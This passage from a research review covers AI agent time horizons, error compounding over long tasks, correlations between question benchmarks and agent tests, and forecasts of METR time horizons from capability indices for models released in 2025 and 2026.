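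In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but k hardly changed between generations.

#### Why the hazard appears to fall

One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, a model might have a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard within each group. Over all the tasks, its 50% horizon would then be about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. Ord had raised this possibility in 2025. GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which fits this explanation because equally difficult tasks would have given mostly mixed results.

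The other explanation is that agents recover from errors. An agent that gets through the first part of a task has probably understood it, and may be able to fix later mistakes. Humans seem to do this better. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would therefore predict a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord pointed out that this evidence is ambiguous, because the human results combine people of different ability, which would also make the hazard appear to fall.

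METR's scores cannot separate the two explanations because they record only whether each run passed or failed the whole task, not when the agent went wrong. The evidence that tasks differ in difficulty is more direct than the evidence for recovery.

The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, each fitting better for seven models, but according to Ord, Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

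### Experiments on long execution

To observe errors step by step, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models stayed correct for more turns than small ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first step.

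The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost without error when they did only one. Their accuracy fell when they had to do both while keeping track of the total, and it fell further as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when their history contained more mistakes. Very large models stayed nearly perfect when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and it contradicts the assumption that errors are independent.

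Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering did not have this problem. Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even very large models could do no more than six without reasoning, but when models reasoned, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet did 432, Grok 4 did 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. If errors had been equally likely at each addition, GPT-5's accuracy per addition would have been about 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 99.8%. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would then account for an eighteenfold difference in length.

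These sums are far simpler than real work, but similar failures occur in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These percentages are approximate because they depend on the researchers' judgment. METR's review of GPT-4's runs also fits this pattern, since the most common failure was repeating an action that had already failed.

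#### Different steps fail at different rates

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, process 400 records in a row with its reasoning switched off. The model had to number each record, add two figures and flag any code it had seen before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but its error rate in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, when it had more codes to remember and some duplicates were much further apart. When Serval secretly added 10 to the count in the model's history, the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before each message corrected the model's count within two steps.

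A larger model did much better than the usual pessimistic calculation implies. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute a cryptographic code through 196 tool calls, copying the results of each call into later ones. By that calculation, 99% accuracy per call would give a 14% chance of success. The model got the code exactly right in 21 (62%) of the 34 runs that produced an answer. Another 71 runs produced no answer. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 20%, but some were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

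The model usually failed early unless its earlier reasoning was kept in its context. Its errors were also far from random, since seven long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the calculation. A single accuracy per step therefore describes even this mechanical task poorly, and changing the software around a model can let an agent complete longer tasks without any change to the model.

#### Correcting errors along the way

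A system can complete much longer sequences if it catches mistakes before they spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in over a million steps. MAKER gives each step to a separate agent and takes repeated votes on the answer. If errors are independent and each attempt is 99% accurate, a majority of three attempts is wrong at most 0.03% of the time. This raises the number of steps a system has a 50% chance of completing without error from 69 to about 2,300.

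In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, however, voting brought only a marginal improvement. Splitting a task into isolated steps can also fail. *LEAD* (2026) reports that strict splitting stopped working beyond size 11 of a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, while its own method let OpenAI's o4-mini solve the puzzle up to size 13. Most projects are also harder to split than the Tower of Hanoi. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By a long task, it means something more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

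### Training compute and time horizons

If lower error rates lengthen horizons, training larger models should lengthen them steadily, even when question scores are close to their maximum. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examined this within two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same training methods but differ in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them.

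On logarithmic scales, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within groups of results, or 95% after an adjustment for models that were too large or too small for their amount of training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. In the compounding formula, that increase corresponds to cutting the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.35%, which would add only about two thirds of a percentage point to a question score.

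The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The 30 data points come from only two families, and the line levels off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, including GPQA. They measured only the Llama models on METR's tasks, and did so less carefully than usual. The study therefore can't independently prove that question scores and agent results rise together.

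Whitfill and colleagues also argued that if growth in compute halves, growth in horizons will halve too. Using OpenAI's own projections of its spending, they forecast a 50% horizon of one month in 2033, four years later than the simple trend implies. They assumed that better training methods come from computing power for experiments, and they excluded the possibility that AI systems speed up research enough to remove the limit.

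### What the formula leaves out

The compounding formula starts from a given set of steps, but an agent usually has to work out what they are. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that in real tasks the number of actions and the difficulty of each depend on the plan. An agent can also misunderstand the goal. If it does so at the start of 30% of its assignments, it can complete at most 70% of them, however accurately it carries out each step, so it has no 80% horizon.

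The formula also treats every mistake as final and equally serious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace, and one of those two sent a message to the wrong person. Most other mistakes in such a run might be harmless or easy to undo. Undoing them still takes time, and repeated failures can turn a twenty-step task into an eighty-step one.

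Noticing mistakes may matter as much as avoiding them. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so its 50% length is 693 steps instead of 69. Agents could therefore become much better at long tasks without becoming more accurate on single questions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that recovery from errors increasingly depends on the software around the model, and that no theory yet predicts how performance declines with task length.

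An agent can fix an error most easily when something exposes it, such as a program crash. If it chooses an unpromising research question or writes a misleading summary, there is no such signal, and it may build on the mistake for days. All of METR's tasks are scored automatically, so even a curve that fitted them perfectly would not show how error rates behave in work that can't be checked quickly.

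## Correlations: do models that answer questions well also act well?

The compounding formula explains how question scores and agent results could diverge, but only test results can show whether they do. If the same models score highest on both kinds of test, question scores are a useful guide to how well models perform as agents.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found early evidence that models that answer questions well also act well. It described about 100 public models by a few underlying abilities, and found that scores on simpler, non-agent tests were enough to predict precisely how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents. The models differed widely in ability, though, and predicting that GPT-4 will beat a small model is easier than predicting which of two similar models will score higher.

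*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with tests of general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models. Many safety scores correlated strongly with general capability and training compute, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. Those scores add little information beyond what general tests already measure.

These correlations can be unreliable when they are based on only a few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, found that one measure's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across twenty. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks also disappeared, as their correlation went from −0.64 across seven models to 0.02 across eighteen.

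### Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated pairwise rank correlations among 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's page swaps these two figures, but its newsletter post on the same results, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, confirms that the higher figure is for benchmarks in the same category.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

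These categories don't separate question-answering benchmarks from agent tests. Coding, for example, can mean either writing a short function or fixing a bug in a large project. The ECI's correlations with the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but the ECI is calculated from these same benchmarks, which explains much of the correlation.

Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the median over all the pairs is more reliable than the figure for any one pair.

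### Why models from different years rank alike

Epoch AI points out a more serious problem: models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. METR's time horizons are an extreme case, since they cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could differ more easily from those of other benchmarks.

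An invented example shows how large this effect can be:

| Model | Year | Questions passed | Agent tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| B | 2023 | 55% | 16% |
| C | 2023 | 58% | 8% |
| D | 2023 | 61% | 13% |
| E | 2025 | 80% | 45% |
| F | 2025 | 83% | 58% |
| G | 2025 | 86% | 41% |
| H | 2025 | 89% | 52% |

Across all eight models, the rank correlation is 0.76, slightly above Epoch AI's median. Within each year's group of four models, it is exactly zero. Someone could predict from the question scores alone that the 2025 models would be better agents than the 2023 ones, but not which 2025 model would be best.

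Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time from the real scores of 19 models on MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. For each test, Krakauer fitted a straight line of score against release date and measured how far each model was above or below it. Models that scored well for their date on one test usually did so on the others, with a mean correlation of 0.71. Release dates therefore explain only part of the agreement between these tests. None of the five is an agent test, so the result doesn't show that this is also true of agent tests.

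Krakauer also looked at shorter periods, using four of the tests. The mean correlation was 0.90 for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for seven models from the following six months, and 0.43 for four models released after that, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a change. Saturation may also have contributed to the decline.

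### Models of the same generation

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at answering questions than at acting. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) lists it among the models METR evaluated that summer. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 39 minutes, compared with about 90 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than o3 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score of 59.6% on SWE-Bench Verified was a better guide to its horizon, since by one rough conversion that score corresponded to about 50 minutes.

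METR's intervals are wide, so the gap between 39 and 90 minutes is less certain than it looks. But the models did largely the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks would have affected all of them to some extent. This case shows that the two rankings can differ, but not how often.

#### Predicting agent results from selected questions

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) studied a larger group of models from roughly one generation. They tried to predict how 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, would score on four agent tests. Three of the tests involve software: SWE-Bench Verified, a version of it with images, and SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests that expose a bug. In the fourth, GAIA, a general assistant has to find answers using the web and other tools.

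For each agent test, Song and colleagues selected 100 items from 19 benchmarks that need no agent, such as MMLU, GPQA and short programming exercises. They then fitted a formula to predict a model's agent score from its results on those items. To check the method, they left out one model at a time, repeated the selection and fitting with the other 13, and predicted the left-out model's score.

| Agent test | Rank correlation between predicted and real scores | The same without resampling | Average error with resampling |
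|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.79 | 0.71 | 5.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.67 | 0.39 | 2.1 points |
| SWE-Bench Multimodal | 0.89 | 0.69 | 2.2 points |
| SWT-Bench | 0.89 | 0.82 | 5.1 points |

To keep the formula from fitting noise, Song and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of tasks from each agent test, recalculated the models' scores, and trained the formula on all the resulting sets of scores. The full method put pairs of models in the right order 84% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agent tests.

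This is good evidence that short items can predict agent results even among models of similar age. But Song and colleagues picked these items because they predicted well, and with nearly 60,000 candidates and only 13 models, many items will match the order of the models by chance. For example, the lasso, a standard statistical method, ranked the models on SWE-Bench Verified perfectly when their scores were included in the fit, but its correlation fell to 0.15 for models left out.

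SWE-Bench Verified tests code editing and contains no images, yet 63 of the 100 items that best predicted scores on it were visual puzzles or questions about pictures of web pages. Song and colleagues think these items were useful because they separated the leading models most clearly, whereas most of the models could already do the short coding exercises. Evaluators would therefore have to choose new items as models improve, and could not assume that an ordinary MMLU or GPQA score would predict performance as well.

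#### Comparing whole benchmarks

Correlations are lower when researchers use existing question benchmarks without selecting items. *AgentVQA* (2026) introduces a benchmark of the visual understanding that agents need. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (academic questions about images), and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, came second on AgentVQA and fifth on GPQA Diamond.

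Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The comparison used only 150 GPQA questions, so a model that answers 85% correctly has a standard error of about three points, which is enough to reorder models with close scores. Agreement was much better when the skills matched. Across 12 models, scores on AgentVQA's spatial planning section had a correlation of 0.895 with scores on the physical tasks of SpatialWorld, an interactive test.

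Agents also seem to need skill at reading long documents, because the record of their earlier actions keeps growing. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models' scores on long-document tests with their scores on four kinds of agent work. The correlations were weak throughout, and close to zero for coding and tool use. These results are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because they were calculated from differences between pairs of models instead of the models' ranks.

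Some question benchmarks are also poor predictors because they are saturated. Most of the models compared in *APTBench* (2025) scored between 80% and 90% on MMLU and GSM8K, but their scores on SWE-Bench Verified ranged from around 20% to over 60%.

Scores on harder question-answering benchmarks correlate better with performance on autonomous tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that SWE-Bench Verified correlates strongly with two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH-500. Their data cover 84 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, so part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones.

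Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried to fill in missing scores across 133 benchmarks. In one experiment, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from earlier models and five randomly chosen scores from each new model. For a typical model, half of the predictions were within 4.8 points of the actual score. In another experiment, they hid every benchmark in the same category as the one they were predicting and found no detectable increase in error, which suggests that predictions don't depend on having scores from a similar test. These figures combine all kinds of benchmarks, so they don't show how large the errors are for agent tests alone.

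### One ability or several?

If one general ability determined most scores, question benchmarks would predict agent results. Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such an ability. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first principal component accounts for about half of the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a question-answering benchmark, 0.23 for SWE-Bench Verified, which tests agents on software engineering, and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Models that do well on questions therefore tend to do well on at least some agent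 tests.

The next component is much weaker, but it separates agent tests from some of the others:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
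| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included GPT-5. The component measures only what general ability does not explain, so a model with a low score can still be a good agent. GPT-5, for example, had a longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4, but its lead in other areas was even larger.

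Epoch AI found that this component was only about as large as random data might produce. It also estimated the many missing scores from the most similar models, which could make the data look more orderly than they are. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

#### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, they have many unrelated abilities, which rise together only because companies work on all of them at once.

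Question scores are a more reliable early warning if the correlation is deep, because a company could not then greatly improve its agents without also raising its question scores. If the correlation is contingent, a company could greatly improve its agents alone by spending more on training for agent work and less on everything else.

Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies also buy large amounts of specialised training data, which would be less necessary if ability transferred easily between tasks. But they might buy it even if the training transferred well.

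A better test would be to take an unusual task that no company has trained on and see whether models' results on it follow their general ability. If they did, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get more attention, which would bias the choice of task.

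#### Other attempts to count abilities

The share of variation that a general component explains depends heavily on the choice of tests and models. It was 90% for Krakauer's five tests, or 77% after removing the effect of release dates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's figure of about half comes from a more varied set that includes several agent tests.

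Studies also disagree about what the next component is. In Epoch AI's analysis, it separates research-level mathematics from agent tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that it groups contest mathematics with agent tests that involve searching the web, and separates both from coding and long documents. These results show no consistent division between answering questions and acting.

A single scale is harder to defend when the data include people as well as models. Most humans find the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. In August 2026, researchers extended the ECI's formula to four abilities and included nine groups of humans alongside the models. They named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy QA, which covers older question benchmarks. The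 agentic ability depends mainly on long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index.

This version was much better than a version with one ability at predicting held-out scores, although some of the improvement may come from the human results. It put the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but only about level with a skilled generalist in agentic capabilities. On this evidence, models in mid-2026 still performed worse relative to humans on agentic tasks than on question answering.

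The estimates of the four abilities depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits gave conflicting results. To get consistent estimates, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on earlier ones from the same family. Even then, four of the ten fits gave different agentic scores to the human groups and to 18 older or smaller models. The human groups' agentic scores are based on only a handful of measurements, so the comparison with a skilled generalist is very uncertain.

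#### The objection to factor studies

The ADeLe Team, which rates how much of each ability a test question requires, objects to inferring abilities from correlations at all. This works for humans because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling a wide range of tests. But AI models change every few months, and the sets of benchmarks are narrow. The team notes that Epoch AI's component analysis, for example, used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests.

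These analyses also miss any ability that all the models have or all of them lack, because it explains none of the differences between them. Hardly any model could complete a long task before 2023, so a factor analysis of models from that time could not have found an agentic ability, however important it later became.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites the conflicting results of earlier studies as evidence and describes two of them. One used 29 models and found three abilities, labeled comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The other found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

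This objection applies mainly to treating components as real abilities. It is weaker against the simpler finding that scores on different tests usually rise and fall together, though that too could change with a new generation of models.

The team's alternative is to define 18 abilities in advance, rate how much of each a task requires, and compare those ratings with what a model can do. The team used this method to predict whether 15 models would succeed on individual questions from unfamiliar tests. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time. The benchmarks the team lists are question-answering tests such as MMLU-Pro and the LSAT, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well for agents.

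## Predicting time horizons from index scores

Forecasting a new model's time horizon from its index score is a harder test than correlating results that are already public, because the analyst has to make the estimate before METR publishes a measurement and can't change the method afterwards to improve the fit. Analysts made such forecasts for several models between December 2025 and April 2026.

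### From an index score to a horizon

The usual method is linear regression. The analyst takes all the models that have both an index score and a METR horizon, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the score. To forecast a new model's horizon, the analyst reads the logarithm off the line at that model's score and converts it back into minutes. Because the line is fitted to logarithms, each extra index point lengthens the predicted horizon by the same percentage.

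Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models in METR's data and tested it on the rest. On the scale they used before Epoch AI rescaled it for the ECI, the formula is:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on this scale, so the formula gives a horizon of about 181 minutes, compared with METR's original estimate of 137. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a capability of 2.22, which gives a horizon of 37 minutes, compared with METR's 59.

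The line had an R² of 0.85, meaning it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than guessing the average for every model, and a negative value is worse than that. GPQA Diamond alone had an R² of 0.75, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 0.62. SWE-Bench Verified had a negative R², although it is an agent test. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR horizon, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high values are easy to get with so few models.

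### The five-point rule

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The formula above implies about 4.5 points per doubling, since a doubling takes 0.19 units of capability and the 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 20 ECI points.

The rule works well for o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI gives o3 an ECI of 147.06, 2.94 points below GPT-5's 150. Under the rule, GPT-5's horizon should be 1.5 times as long as o3's. METR's original estimate for o3 was about 90 minutes, so the rule gives 135 minutes for GPT-5, and METR estimated 137. On the newer TH1.1 suite, the rule gives 180 minutes for GPT-5, and METR's estimate is 203.

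The rule works less well for o1, which has an ECI of 142.67 and a TH1.1 horizon of 39 minutes. Starting from o1, it gives GPT-5 a horizon of 107 minutes, about half of METR's estimate. But starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an ECI of 130 and a horizon of 11 minutes, it gives 182 minutes, which is close to METR's estimate. The horizon doubled about every 7 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and about every 3 points between o1 and GPT-5. One possible reason is that o1 was better at answering hard questions than at carrying out tasks. Another is measurement error, since METR's interval for o1 runs from 22 to 67 minutes.

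### Forecasts for three models in December 2025

In December 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to forecast the time horizons of three new models. Aigazine reported forecasts of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, based on a fit with an R² of 0.92. METR's TH1.1 estimates are 3.7 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, so Gemini 3 Pro had the longest forecast but the shortest measured horizon.

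Part of the error may come from METR's switch to a new task suite, TH1.1. Epoch AI had fitted its line to horizons from the original suite, and GPT-5's estimate rose by about half after the switch. The switch could explain much of the error for GPT-5.2, but not for Claude Opus 4.5, which already had a horizon of about five hours on the original suite.

A line with a high R² can still make such mistakes, because R² mostly reflects how well the line separates weak models from strong ones, and these three models were all within a factor of 1.6 of one another.

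### A forecast that changed in February 2026

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. A forecaster on an online forum tried to estimate both models' time horizons before METR published them. Some recent models had few scores in Epoch AI's data, so the forecaster added four tests: SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, GDPval-AA (professional work) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). The forecaster recalculated the index from ten agent and hard reasoning tests and fitted a line to eight models, giving the strongest model twice the weight of the weakest.

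The two new models had only one test in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%. Yet the fit predicted a much longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, largely because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest test in the index. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published the scores that made their models look best, and settled on 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

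Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. With these included, the program rated ARC-AGI-2 as easier than before and SWE-Bench Pro as harder. The forecast for GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of the one for Claude Opus 4.6, though there were no new tests of either model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the longest forecast, at 11 hours.

METR published its results on 20 February, the day the forecaster posted the revision. After a correction in March, its estimates are 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The first fit had put the models in the same order as METR, and adding more data reversed that order. But METR's intervals for the two models overlap, so their true order is uncertain.

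### Forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) forecast the model's time horizon the same day. Donahue calculated an index from the scores that AI companies report for their own models, then fitted a line to 14 models released after companies began training models to reason at length. The line had an R² of 0.977 and predicted a 50% horizon of 16.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours for Mythos Preview. When Donahue left out one model at a time and predicted its horizon from the others, the median error was 9%.

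The predicted time horizon depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. On a larger set of 19 models, a straight line gave 15.9 hours, a quadratic 27.1 and a cubic 7.7. The quadratic and cubic both had an R² above 0.95, so their fit to past models was little help in choosing between them.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which Anthropic calculates from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic had published the results only as a chart, so the post read the values off it and fitted a line with an R² above 0.99. The line gave Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, it gave 18.8 and 2.6 hours. The post warned that METR was unlikely to report 50% horizons this long,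 because METR's longest task took 30 hours.

In May, METR published a time-horizon estimate of roughly 17 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It listed Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon estimate.

| Model | Basis of forecast | Forecast 50% horizon | METR's estimate | METR's interval |
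|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | ECI, December 2025 | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.3–6.5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | ECI, December 2025 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 3.2–14.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ECI, December 2025 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extended ECI and judgement, February 2026 | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Extended ECI and judgement, February 2026 | 8.25 hours | 5.8 hours | 3.2–14.3 hours |
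| Claude Mythos Preview | Companies' own scores, April 2026 | 16.4 hours | About 17 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AECI, April 2026 | 40.3 hours | About 17 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

Six of the seven forecasts fall within METR's intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is weak evidence of accuracy. For example, the interval for Mythos Preview includes both forecasts for that model, 16.4 and 40.3 hours, although one is about two and a half times the other. That interval also lies entirely within METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so these measurements can't show that the newer model has a longer horizon.

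The 80% horizon allows a better comparison because it is well within the range of METR's tasks. According to gentic.news (2026), Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours. Donahue's forecast of 2.7 hours was somewhat too short, and the AECI forecast of 5.5 hours was too long.

### Where the errors come from

#### The choice of scores

AI companies decide which scores to publish and how to run the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold as Claude Opus 4.6, but Donahue lists the 77.3% that OpenAI reported. In earlier work, Donahue and colleagues found that companies' own scores were on average 1.13 percentage points higher than independent ones. To limit this bias in the ECI, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. Outsiders can't do the same for the AECI because most of its benchmarks are private.

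Forecasts from a single benchmark vary even more. Donahue's fits predicted a horizon for Mythos Preview of 5.4 hours from its GPQA Diamond score and 18.1 hours from its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Donahue's fit for SWE-Bench Verified predicted 11.3 hours from the model's score of 93.9%, while another analyst calculated 34.4 hours from the same score. That analyst had little confidence in the result because nobody knew how much the benchmark's faulty tasks limited the highest score a model could reach.

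#### Extrapolating from a few models

Small samples can make a fit look better than it is. Donahue's line for BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, had an R² of 0.968 but was fitted to only four models. When Donahue left out each model in turn, the median error was 28%.

A forecast for the most capable model also has to extend the line beyond the existing data. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview is about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6. At 5 points per doubling, that gap would lengthen a 12-hour horizon to about 36 hours. Another analyst assumed a faster rate, equivalent to 2.8 points per doubling, and got 87 hours from the same gap.

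Donahue's forecast of 16.4 hours for Mythos Preview was close to METR's estimate partly because the line put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 9 hours, when METR had measured 12. On the line, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 1.8 times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's. Multiplying the measured 12 hours by 1.8 would have given a forecast of about 22 hours.

The relationship may not be a straight line. In Donahue's data, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have index scores of 85, 109 and 112 but the same four-minute horizon. Fithian found that difficulty does not rise steadily with the logarithm of human working time, which is another reason to expect the line to bend.

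#### The limits of METR's tasks

An accurate forecast could still appear wrong because METR's estimates depend on which tasks it uses. The February forecast of 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was 27% below METR's main estimate but 21% above its estimate excluding the public tasks.

The suite also had few tasks left that were hard enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of them at least once. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, based mainly on the trend over time. By March, Cotra expected it to exceed 100 hours, if it was still measurable.

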